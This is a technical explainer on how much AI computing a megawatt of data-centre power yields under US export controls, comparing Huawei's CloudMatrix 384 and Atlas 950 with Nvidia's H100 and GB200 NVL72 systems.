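# How Export-Controlled and Domestic AI Chips Give States Different Computing Capacity per Megawatt

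## How electrical power becomes AI computing capacity

Large AI models run on thousands of specialised chips in data centres. The industry usually measures a data centre's size by the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts (millions of watts). That figure is only a rough guide to how much AI computing the building can do, because chips differ widely in how much arithmetic they perform per watt. The chips available also differ by country. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips, above all to China. Chinese companies have had to use domestic chips, such as Huawei's Ascend series, and export-grade chips, which foreign makers designed with reduced performance to comply with the rules. They also use better foreign chips that they bought before the rules tightened, rent abroad or smuggle in.

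A megawatt therefore tends to yield less computing in China than in the United States. This difference matters to analysts, who often have to infer a facility's computing from its electrical load, and it would matter to any international agreement that limited AI by limiting power. Both require a conversion factor, which is the assumed amount of computing per megawatt for a given kind of hardware.

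### From the grid connection to the chip

AI chips mostly multiply and add numbers that have a fractional part. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and engineers measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second, and an exaFLOP/s is 10^18. The computing capacity of a set of chips is the peak speed at which they can work, while the computing used to train a model is a total number of operations, calculated by multiplying speed by time.

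Some of the electricity that enters a data centre goes to cooling and lighting or is lost in the power supply. The rest, which runs the servers and network equipment, is called IT power. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of total power to IT power, so a data centre with a PUE of 1.4 needs 1.4 megawatts for every megawatt of IT power.

PUE is usually calculated from energy use over a period such as a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the size of data centres from satellite images and public documents. Its *Methodology* instead uses peak PUE, which is a facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. The peak figure should be slightly higher, since cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud operators, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. For comparison, it cites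 a 2025 average of 1.09 across Google's own sites and an industry average of 1.44 for data centres of 30 megawatts or more.

The number of AI chips that a given amount of IT power can run is that power divided by the system power per chip. System power per chip includes the chip's own power and its share of the power used by the server's ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans, and by the switches and storage outside the server. Dividing by the chip's own rating alone would give far too many chips.

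Finally, no real workload keeps a chip at its peak rate. Chips sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips, and the share of the peak that a workload achieves is its utilisation. The whole chain is then:

IT power = facility power ÷ PUE

number of chips = IT power ÷ system power per chip

operations per second = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation

### A worked example with H100 chips

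Suppose a data centre can draw 100 megawatts and holds only H100s, the Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022 and that analysts now use as a benchmark. If its peak PUE is 1.4, its IT power is 100 ÷ 1.4, or about 71.4 megawatts.

Nvidia rates its H100 server, which holds eight chips, at a maximum of about 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for the IT equipment outside the AI servers, which brings the system power to about 1,454 watts per chip. At that rate, 71.4 megawatts can power about 49,100 chips. Nvidia's *Electrical Specifications* for large installations put four of these servers in a typical rack, so the building would hold about 1,500 racks drawing about 41 kilowatts each.

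Nvidia's datasheet lists a peak rate of 3,958 teraFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second) for 8-bit numbers. According to a footnote, this is the rate "with sparsity", and the ordinary rate is half as high. Sparsity is a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros that occur in a regular pattern, and according to Epoch AI, most training of leading models does not use it. The usable peak is therefore 1,979 teraFLOP/s per chip, or about 97 exaFLOP/s for 49,100 chips.

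If utilisation is 40 percent, a figure assumed for this example, the building performs about 39 exaFLOP/s of useful work, and a 90-day training run would use about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. At 30 percent, a run of the same length would use 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Real rates vary with the model, the software and the size of the cluster. Utilisation is the only term in the chain that an outsider cannot get from a datasheet or a photograph, which is a good reason to compare states by peak capacity first and treat utilisation separately.

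Computing capacity is often expressed in H100-equivalents, or H100e, which allow comparisons between different chips. Epoch AI calculates a site's H100e by dividing the combined peak 8-bit rate of its chips, without sparsity, by the H100's 1,979 teraFLOP/s. Each H100 counts as 1, so the building above has 49,100 H100e. A chip half as fast would count as 0.5. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, uses the unit but warns that it leaves out memory and software. Nvidia's export-grade H20, for example, has a low H100e rating but runs trained models well.

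### Why a factor needs a precision and a boundary

The example yields a conversion factor of 0.97 exaFLOP/s per megawatt for 8-bit arithmetic, with power measured at the building. The figure is useful only when both conditions are stated.

The first label on a peak figure is the precision, the number format in which the chip calculates. A format with fewer bits stores each number more coarsely and lets the same circuits do more operations per second. BF16 uses 16 bits, FP8 and INT8 use 8, and FP4 uses 4; INT8 handles only whole numbers. On the H100, moving from BF16 to FP8 doubles the peak rate, and Nvidia counts another doubling for sparsity, so correct peak figures for the same chip can differ by a factor of four.

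The second label is the boundary, which defines the equipment whose power is counted. The table applies both labels to the H100, and all its performance figures exclude sparsity.

| Boundary | Power per H100 | H100s per megawatt | BF16, exaFLOP/s per megawatt | FP8, exaFLOP/s per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | 700 W | 1,429 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Server | 1,275 W | 784 | 0.78 | 1.55 |
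| All IT equipment | 1,454 W | 688 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| Building, peak PUE 1.4 | 2,035 W | 491 | 0.49 | 0.97 |

Compute per megawatt falls by a factor of 2.9 from the top row to the bottom. Precision and sparsity account for another factor of four, so the highest figure for the H100 is almost twelve times the lowest. That gap is large enough to hide most of the real differences between chips. Some vendors now sell a rack, or a group of racks, as a single system and quote its power with the internal network included. This boundary covers more than the server but less than the full IT equipment.

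Both kinds of mistake are easy to make. Nvidia's *HGX H100 PCF Summary*, a document on the product's carbon footprint, gives a typical power of 5,600 watts for eight H100s, but this covers only the board that carries the chips. Treating it as the power of a whole server would overstate compute per megawatt by about 80 percent. When Epoch AI lacks server data for a non-Nvidia chip, it multiplies the chip's power by 1.74, a ratio taken from a newer Nvidia rack. This shortcut is sensible but can mislead. The H100's ratio is 2.08, so using 1.74 would overestimate the number of H100s in a building by about a fifth.

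Comparisons of countries' computing capacity can mislead when the figures use different numerical precisions. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the leading US laboratories with the equivalent of 2.21 million H100s at the end of 2024. It counts each H100 as 4 petaFLOP/s and finds that the total is roughly 30 times the 300 exaFLOP/s that China had set as a target for its national computing network. But 4 petaFLOP/s is the H100's 8-bit rate with sparsity, and the essay gives no precision for the Chinese target. If that target refers to 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, the comparable American figure is about 2,190 exaFLOP/s, or about 7 times the target.

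### Why older manufacturing and scarce memory cost energy

Compute per megawatt is the inverse of the energy used per operation. If each operation uses one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule), one megawatt supports exactly one exaFLOP/s. The H100 uses about 0.35 picojoules per 8-bit operation counting only the chip's power, and about 1.03 counting the whole building's.

Most of the power that reaches the chip goes into switching transistors. Each switch moves a little electric charge through a transistor and the wire attached to it. The energy this takes is roughly proportional to C × V², where C is the capacitance of those parts (the charge they hold per volt) and V is the voltage. A newer manufacturing process prints smaller transistors closer together, with shorter wires between them, which lowers C. It usually also allows a slightly lower voltage, and because energy depends on the square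 of the voltage, a 10 percent cut in voltage saves 19 percent of the energy. A chip made on an older process therefore uses more energy to do the same computation.

How much efficiency a chip loses by using an older process depends on its design. A designer limited to an older process can recover some of the efficiency by spreading the work over more silicon and running it more slowly at a lower voltage. This requires a larger chip, which is more likely to contain a defect. Because design affects efficiency in this way, the density of a process is a poor guide to its energy use. The best process of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the one Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips, according to Epoch AI. This does not mean that SMIC's chips need twice the energy.

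The logic die, the part of the chip that calculates, has little room to store data, so leading AI chips place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside it. HBM consists of stacked memory dies joined to the logic die by thousands of very fine wires. Because these wires are short and numerous, HBM can supply far more data per second than ordinary memory on a circuit board. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and can read 3.35 terabytes from it per second.

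At its 8-bit peak, the H100 has to perform about 590 operations on every byte it fetches from memory to keep its logic fully busy. Training usually involves many operations per byte, and so does the first stage of answering a user, when the model processes the whole prompt at once. Writing out the answer requires more memory bandwidth relative to arithmetic, because the chip rereads the model's stored parameters for each new piece of text. Idle logic still draws some power, as do the rest of the server and the cooling. A chip with too little memory bandwidth can therefore perform poorly per megawatt in use even if its peak rate per megawatt is respectable.

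### What the US controls restrict

The controls apply at several points in this chain, and the oldest cover finished chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, issued the first rules in October 2022. As ChinaTalk recounts, they restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but almost the same arithmetic speed, so Chinese buyers lost almost no peak compute per megawatt. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rules to limit arithmetic speed much more strictly, and Nvidia had to cut most of the peak arithmetic speed from its next chip for China, the H20.

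The Bureau of Industry and Security later loosened this part of the system. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but calculates at the same rate, so licensed buyers get the efficiency of a 2022 design. Among other conditions, exports of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold in the United States, and an American laboratory must test each shipment. Applicants must also report each chip's processing performance and peak power consumption, which lets the agency calculate a conversion factor for every licensed model, though only for the chip alone.

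China's access to these chips has since narrowed. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from this family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but its interim chief executive said in mid-November that shipments had stopped and that the company had no current plans for more, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing has also restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November while the Chinese government withheld approval for large-scale imports. China's reliance on less efficient domestic chips is therefore now partly Beijing's choice.

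A second set of controls applies to the machines that make chips. Epoch AI estimates that without the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, SMIC cannot go beyond the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade. (These names once referred to the size of a feature but now mainly rank generations, with smaller numbers for newer processes.) TSMC will meanwhile advance by several generations. Of all the controls, this one affects the energy per operation of a domestic chip most directly, and it may become stricter. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would extend the restrictions to a broad class of older lithography machines and to the servicing of those already in China, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's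 Access* (2026). The machines come from the Dutch company ASML. In early December the bill was still a proposal, and the Dutch prime minister had called it "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) in the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking equipment to its export controls. Chinese memory makers are about two generations behind, and Epoch AI considers HBM the main limit on Huawei's chip production. Chinese designers can respond by making fewer chips or by fitting some with slower memory, which lowers those chips' utilisation. Making fewer chips leaves compute per megawatt unchanged but reduces the number of megawatts that China can fill with domestic hardware.

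A company could get around old machines at home by designing a chip and ordering it from a foreign chip manufacturer, or foundry, such as TSMC. US rules obstruct this by requiring foundries to treat an advanced logic chip as a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) left fewer ways to show this for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips. As a result, their orders go back to domestic foundries and older processes.

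That rule, in force since 19 November 2026, also covers chips that never enter China. Exporters need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk of diversion, also need a licence, with an exception for American companies operating there. The rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced. Chinese companies had been able to use the most efficient chips, powered by another country's electricity, by renting computing abroad.

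### Megawatt limits

The November rule defines "significant" in units of computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the format. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, so about 758 of them reach the threshold, and they would need roughly 1.1 megawatts of IT power. Applying the rule requires knowing which chips a data centre contains and how many of them serve each customer.

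A megawatt limit is a rule in an agreement that caps the electrical power a party may devote to AI computing, whatever chips it uses. Such a limit is attractive because power is much easier to check than computing. A meter at the substation can measure power continuously, and an inspector can read it without opening a server or learning anything about the models inside. Power use is also hard to hide. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, which the building has to remove, and Epoch AI identifies AI data centres from above by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. Its estimates of IT power from such evidence fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it had six separate indications of each building's total power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

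Smaller data centres can be concealed. Epoch AI acknowledges that it probably misses many below 100 megawatts, and that Amazon's standard buildings have no cooling fans visible from outside. The CSIS essay suggests that China could hide even a large cluster at an aluminium smelter or in an industrial park beside a hydroelectric dam, where normal consumption would mask the extra load, but it gives no example of this happening. A large smelter draws several hundred megawatts, so it could plausibly mask the electrical load, but the cooling would be harder to disguise. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the scale the essay discusses, needs about 145 megawatts of IT power and some 200 megawatts for the whole building. Its operator would have to install enough cooling equipment to remove that heat, and satellites can photograph the equipment.

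## Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 compared with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72

An inspector who has read a substation's meter needs a conversion factor to turn megawatts into computing capacity. For Chinese hardware, commentators often take that factor from a comparison of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis in April 2025, the month Huawei released its system. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) found that Huawei's system was faster but did much less computing per watt. Both companies have since announced newer systems, but people still quote the comparison, sometimes wrongly.

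### One rack and sixteen racks

CloudMatrix 384 uses the Ascend 910C, a chip that combines two identical logic dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory in one package. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), written on Huawei's behalf, describes servers that each hold eight of these chips and four CPUs, with four servers to a rack. Twelve racks therefore hold the 384 chips, and another four contain network switches. The GB200 NVL72 fits 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and 36 CPUs into a single liquid-cooled rack.

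Both companies link their chips this tightly because a large model does not fit on one chip, and the chips that share it have to exchange results constantly. Nvidia's rack keeps the chips close enough to the switches to connect them with 5,184 copper cables. Copper carries signals this fast for only a metre or two, so CloudMatrix, which spans sixteen racks, needs optical fibre. It has 6,912 transceivers, small modules at the ends of the fibres that turn electrical signals into light and back and draw power continuously.

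Huawei accepts this complication because its chip is slower than Nvidia's. The 910C performs about 780 trillion BF16 operations per second and a Blackwell chip 2,500 trillion, so Huawei needs more than three chips to match one of Nvidia's. The CloudMatrix 384 has more than five chips for each one in the GB200 NVL72, so its total throughput is higher. The table gives SemiAnalysis's original figures, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, and the peak rates exclude sparsity.

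| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix ÷ GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Peak BF16 rate, petaFLOP/s | 300 | 180 | 1.67 |
| System power, kW | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |
| Memory capacity, TB | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |

Huawei rates the chip slightly lower, at 752 trillion operations per second, or 289 petaFLOP/s for the system. China Research Collective's *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode* (2026) also gives about 289 petaFLOP/s, and places the first installation at a data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Nvidia's product page lists 360 petaFLOP/s for BF16, twice the figure in the table, because it counts sparsity. Comparing that number with Huawei's 300 would make CloudMatrix look like the slower system and double the apparent efficiency gap.

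### From four times the power to 2.3 times the gap

The calculation takes three divisions:

power: 559 ÷ 145 = 3.86

computing: 300 ÷ 180 = 1.67

power per unit of computing: 3.86 ÷ 1.67 = 2.3

CloudMatrix therefore uses about 2.3 times as much electricity as the GB200 NVL72 for the same peak BF16 computing. It delivers 0.54 exaFLOP/s per megawatt, compared with 1.24 for Nvidia's system. A hundred megawatts would run about 179 CloudMatrix systems, with a combined peak of 54 exaFLOP/s, or about 690 of Nvidia's racks, with a combined peak of 124 exaFLOP/s.

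The power figures are SemiAnalysis's "all-in" numbers, which cover servers, networking and storage. They may also include a little non-IT power, because *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a SemiAnalysis specification page, includes a share of the cooling in its all-in figure for each chip. Applying a full PUE to these numbers might therefore count part of the cooling twice.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 draws almost four times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 but delivers two thirds more computing, so it uses 2.3 times as much power for the same amount of computing. Matching one CloudMatrix would take 1.67 of Nvidia's racks, which would draw 242 kilowatts, compared with CloudMatrix's 559. Most of the confusion about CloudMatrix comes from mistaking the power ratio for the efficiency ratio. The Tom's Hardware headline accurately gives "4X the power", and the article includes the 2.3 figure for efficiency.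 heise's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* reports that the system draws almost four times as much power as Nvidia's but doesn't calculate their relative efficiency.

Sources also misreport the performance ratio. Tom's Hardware describes CloudMatrix's 300 petaFLOP/s as "166% higher" than Nvidia's 180, when it is 67 percent higher. Using the wrong figure would shrink Nvidia's advantage in computing per megawatt from 2.3 times to about 1.4 times. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Can Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 Outpace Nvidia's GB200?*, a trade summary, puts Huawei ahead by about 70 percent "on a per-GPU basis", but that is the whole system's advantage, and each Huawei chip is 69 percent slower than Nvidia's.

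Racks are also a poor unit of comparison. Press reports call both products "rack-scale", but CloudMatrix fills sixteen racks and the NVL72 fills one. On average, each Huawei rack draws about 35 kilowatts and contributes 19 petaFLOP/s, while Nvidia's single rack draws 145 kilowatts and delivers 180 petaFLOP/s. Comparing single racks could make Huawei's design look more frugal because its rack draws only a quarter of the power, even though it delivers about a tenth of the computing. The full Huawei system draws 559 kilowatts. Mistaking that figure for the draw of one rack would put the sixteen racks at almost 9 megawatts, sixteen times their actual draw.

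### How much to trust the ratio

SemiAnalysis has changed its numbers since April 2025. In the article by Patel and colleagues, CloudMatrix now draws 4.1 times the power of Nvidia's system and 2.5 times the power per operation, though the subtitle gives the second figure as 2.6. A lower power estimate for Nvidia's rack would explain most of the change. The SemiAnalysis specification page lists 1.87 kilowatts per Blackwell chip, or about 135 kilowatts for 72 chips, compared with 145 in the original table. Dividing CloudMatrix's 559 kilowatts by 135 gives a power ratio of about 4.15 and an efficiency gap of 2.5. Also using Huawei's own peak rate instead of SemiAnalysis's raises the gap to 2.6. These results match the published numbers, but SemiAnalysis may have reached them another way.

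Other sources give different power figures. ServeTheHome, a site that reviews server hardware, put the GB200 NVL72 at around 120 kilowatts when Nvidia presented it in 2024. Architects' Tech Alliance puts CloudMatrix at "close to 500 kW", which it attributes to SemiAnalysis.

| Figures used | Power ratio | Gap in compute per watt |
|---|---|---|
| Original SemiAnalysis table | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Same, with Huawei's own 289 petaFLOP/s | 3.9 | 2.4 |
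| Nvidia rack at 135 kW | 4.15 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia rack at 135 kW and Huawei at 289 petaFLOP/s | 4.15 | 2.6 |
| Nvidia rack at 120 kW | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| CloudMatrix at 500 kW | 3.4 | 2.1 |

The last two rows deserve little weight. The 120 kilowatts may cover only the rack and not the equipment around it, and the 500 looks loosely rounded, since the same summary also gives the power ratio as 3.9. The remaining figures range from 2.3 to 2.6, a spread of about 13 percent, and mostly come from one firm. "About two and a half times" is as precise as the evidence allows. The second digit depends on rounding, so it is not a sound basis for a treaty or an intelligence estimate.

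The uncertainty on Huawei's side is probably larger than this spread suggests. Every row but the last uses SemiAnalysis's estimate of 559 kilowatts for CloudMatrix. heise's "around 560 kilowatts" and the figure in Tom's Hardware both come from that estimate, so they do not confirm it. Huawei could provide a better figure, but Zuo and colleagues describe the chips, memory and switches in detail without stating the system's power draw. Huawei does publish a figure of about 100 kilowatts for a cabinet of the system's successor, the Atlas 950. If CloudMatrix drew 10 percent less than SemiAnalysis estimates, its conversion factor would rise from 0.54 to 0.60 exaFLOP/s per megawatt. Analysts need that factor, not just the ratio to Nvidia's rack, to estimate a Chinese data centre's computing capacity.

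### Process, design and optics

The 910C's dies are made on a 7-nanometre process. Notebookcheck reports that TSMC makes Blackwell on a newer process, 4NP. A comparison with Nvidia's H100 suggests that this difference explains less of the gap than one might expect.

The CloudMatrix 384 draws 559 kilowatts for 384 chips, or 1,456 watts of system power per 910C. Epoch AI's figure for the H100 is 1,454 watts. At nearly the same power, the 910C delivers 79 percent of the H100's BF16 rate, so Nvidia's 2022 chip is only about 1.3 times as efficient. The GB200 NVL72 is 1.8 times as efficient as the H100, and multiplying the two factors gives roughly the full 2.3-fold gap between Huawei's system and the NVL72. TSMC makes the H100 on its 4N process, a close relative of the 4NP process used for the GB200. Most of the gap between Huawei's system and Nvidia's therefore also exists between two Nvidia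 products with nearly the same transistors.

Per watt of the chip's rated power, Blackwell performs 2.08 trillion BF16 operations per second, 47 percent more than the H100's 1.41 trillion. Nvidia also reduced the power overhead, since one fast chip needs less supporting equipment than several slow ones. About 48 percent of system power reaches the AI chips in an H100 installation, while the share in the GB200 NVL72 is 64 percent by SemiAnalysis's figures.

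The comparison with the H100 is imprecise because the two power figures come from different firms and cover slightly different equipment boundaries. The 910C is also about two years newer than the H100, so Huawei's engineers had longer to compensate for the older process, and the factor of 1.3 probably understates the disadvantage of that process. An exact split would require measuring the 910C's own power draw on the same basis as Nvidia's.

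Because Huawei's chips are slower, matching Nvidia's performance takes more of them and more supporting equipment. Huawei needs about 230 chips and 115 ordinary processors to match one Nvidia rack in BF16, which has 72 chips and 36 processors. Huawei's system also needs a larger network. Zuo and colleagues describe a layout in which CloudMatrix contains 448 switch chips, with seven in each of the 48 servers and 112 in the four switch racks. Nvidia's rack has 18. Huawei's switch chips are much smaller, so the counts don't measure relative power use, but each chip adds to the system's power consumption, and Nvidia's more compact design needs far fewer of them.

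Architects' Tech Alliance estimates that each transceiver draws about 6.5 watts, and it assigns 5,376 of the 6,912 to the network inside the system and 1,536 to links with other systems. All 6,912 would draw roughly 45 kilowatts, or 8 percent of the total. Only the internal transceivers add to Huawei's power use relative to Nvidia's, because Nvidia's racks also use optics to connect to one another. Without the roughly 35 kilowatts drawn by the internal transceivers, the efficiency gap would fall from 2.3 to 2.2.

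The 6.5 watts comes from a republished trade summary, a weak source, but an estimate from Nvidia supports it. *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) quotes the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as estimating that optical links inside the rack would have needed 20 kilowatts for transceivers and signal-boosting chips. That is about 39 watts per terabit per second of bandwidth. The Huawei figures work out at 32 watts, close enough to make 6.5 watts per module believable. With optics, Nvidia's rack would draw 165 kilowatts and the gap would be about 2.0. On either calculation, the optics are a minor cause of the gap. They have attracted a lot of attention because there are so many of them, but most of the difference comes from the chips and the servers around them.

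### Lower precision and memory

A gap of 2.3 applies to BF16. At 8 bits it can stay the same or double, depending on the number format.

The 910C handles 8-bit integers (INT8) at twice its BF16 rate, so CloudMatrix reaches about 600 petaFLOP/s. Nvidia's system reaches 360 without sparsity, also double its BF16 rate. Nvidia's advantage per megawatt is therefore still 2.3 times, with about 1,250 H100-equivalents per megawatt for the GB200 NVL72 and 540 for CloudMatrix. But the 910C has no circuits for FP8. Zuo and colleagues argue that INT8 is about as efficient, and they found that DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese language model, kept its accuracy on 16 benchmarks after conversion to INT8. Substituting INT8 for FP8 therefore seems fair for running a finished model. Training is harder in integers because its numbers span many orders of magnitude. A developer who wants to train in FP8 would have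 to use BF16 on the 910C, which would increase Nvidia's advantage per megawatt to 4.6 times.

The 910C has no native 4-bit format. Nvidia's rack reaches 720 petaFLOP/s in FP4, more than CloudMatrix 384 reaches in INT8, and its advantage in computing per megawatt is again a factor of 4.6.

| Basis of comparison | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Nvidia's advantage per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 300 petaFLOP/s | 180 petaFLOP/s | 2.3 |
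| 8-bit, where INT8 will do | 600 petaFLOP/s | 360 petaFLOP/s | 2.3 |
| 8-bit, where the work needs FP8 | 300 petaFLOP/s (in BF16) | 360 petaFLOP/s | 4.6 |
| 4-bit | 600 petaFLOP/s (in INT8) | 720 petaFLOP/s | 4.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 1.8 |
| Memory capacity | 49.2 TB | 13.8 TB | 1.1 |

Comparing the systems using different number formats can be misleading. For instance, heise lists Huawei's 300 petaFLOP/s in BF16 beside Nvidia's 1,440 petaFLOP/s for 4-bit work with sparsity. It labels both figures correctly, but dividing each by its system's power would give Nvidia more than 18 times Huawei's performance per watt.

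Huawei's system compares best with Nvidia's on memory. Each 910C carries 128 gigabytes of HBM2E, an older type, but Huawei uses enough of it that a megawatt of CloudMatrix systems holds 88 terabytes of fast memory, against 95 for a megawatt of Nvidia's racks. Nvidia has 1.8 times the memory bandwidth per megawatt, a smaller lead than it has in arithmetic. The 910C can perform about 490 INT8 operations for each byte it fetches, and Blackwell about 625 in FP8, so Huawei's chip has more bandwidth relative to its arithmetic. When a model is writing out an answer, its speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, so the bandwidth ratio is probably the better guide to performance per megawatt for that work. Huawei's engineers report good serving speeds on CloudMatrix, but they state them per unit of peak computing, which doesn't account for power.

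SemiAnalysis's later revisions move these ratios as well, to 1.9 for bandwidth and 1.2 for capacity.

### A domestic chip with foreign dies

The 910C is domestic in the sense that Huawei designed it in China, but according to Patel and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the vast majority of the dies in it and its predecessor, the 910B. US sanctions barred Huawei from ordering them, so it bought about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers through another company, Sophgo. SemiAnalysis counts 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 of the single-die 910B and 1.05 million of the 910C.

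Teardowns support this account. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC die in a 910B, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that the firm later found TSMC dies in 910C samples, along with parts from the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix. The memory was HBM2E, and GMX's *Huawei 'powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC'* suggests that Huawei was using stockpiles. These few teardowns cannot establish what share of all 910Cs contains foreign dies.

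SemiAnalysis estimates Huawei's stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung, enough for 1.6 million chips at eight stacks each. Huawei acquired them before the December 2024 controls on HBM. The rules allow exporters to ship HBM that is already attached to a sufficiently slow processor. SemiAnalysis alleges that a contractor used this exemption by mounting HBM2E beside a cheap 16-nanometre chip with low-temperature solder, and that Chinese buyers then removed the memory.

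These origins make CloudMatrix harder to use as a measure of domestic hardware. The ratio of 2.3 is for a Huawei design made on TSMC's 7-nanometre process with Korean memory. SMIC can make the same dies on its own 7-nanometre process, but that process may differ from TSMC's in the voltage it needs and the current it leaks. A 910C from SMIC might match the TSMC version or need more power for the same speed. Comparing the two would require measuring both under the same load, and SemiAnalysis's single figure of 559 kilowatts does not distinguish between them. SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work, is lower, which mainly limits how many chips Huawei can build. It could also reduce compute per megawatt if Huawei sold partly defective dies with some of their circuits switched off.

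Foreign-made dies could supply a large installed base. In CloudMatrix systems, 1.05 million chips would draw about 1,530 megawatts. By September 2026 Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of these systems. A thousand full systems would hold 384,000 chips and draw about 560 megawatts, so TSMC's dies alone could have supplied them all.

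## Huawei's Atlas 950 compared with its predecessor and with newer Nvidia systems

Huawei's next generation of chips, the Ascend 950, depends much more on SMIC than the 910C did, so it is a better test of what domestic hardware can do per megawatt. It comes in two versions with the same logic dies: the 950PR for processing prompts, and the 950DT for training models and generating answers. The 950DT is used in the Atlas 950, the successor to CloudMatrix 384, and is planned for a new building at Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia. Huawei first scheduled the 950DT for the end of 2026 but later planned to have it running in its own cloud by August, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026).

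Huawei's product page gives about 100 kilowatts for one Atlas 950 cabinet of 64 chips, with peak rates of 31.1 petaFLOP/s in BF16, 58.8 in FP8 and 114.1 in FP4. The conversion factors follow directly:

BF16: 31.1 petaFLOP/s ÷ 100 kW = 0.31 exaFLOP/s per megawatt

FP8: 58.8 petaFLOP/s ÷ 100 kW = 0.59 exaFLOP/s per megawatt

The Atlas 950 appears to do 42 percent less 16-bit computing than CloudMatrix with the same electricity. CloudMatrix delivers about 0.54 trillion BF16 operations per second per watt. System power per chip has barely changed, at about 1,560 watts for the 950DT compared with 1,456 for the 910C, but each 950DT performs 486 trillion BF16 operations per second, down from 780 trillion for the 910C.

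### What the 100 kilowatts covers

A drop that large could result from mismatched power figures. If 100 kilowatts is a cabinet's maximum draw and 559 kilowatts is CloudMatrix's typical draw, the comparison makes the Atlas 950 look worse than it is.

The 100 kilowatts is probably a maximum. The same product page mentions a "100 kW power supply", which sounds like a design limit. Huawei also gives 14.5 kilowatts as the maximum input power of its Atlas 650E, an air-cooled server with eight 950DTs. Another version of the specifications, on Huawei's *Atlas 800 AI Server* page, lists "~14.5 kW" under "Power Usage", with the same heading and approximate sign as the Atlas 950's figure. This weakly suggests that the Atlas 950's figure is also a maximum. But CloudMatrix's 559 kilowatts is probably not an everyday average either. For Nvidia's newer racks, SemiAnalysis uses provisioned power, the amount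 an operator has to set aside for a system.

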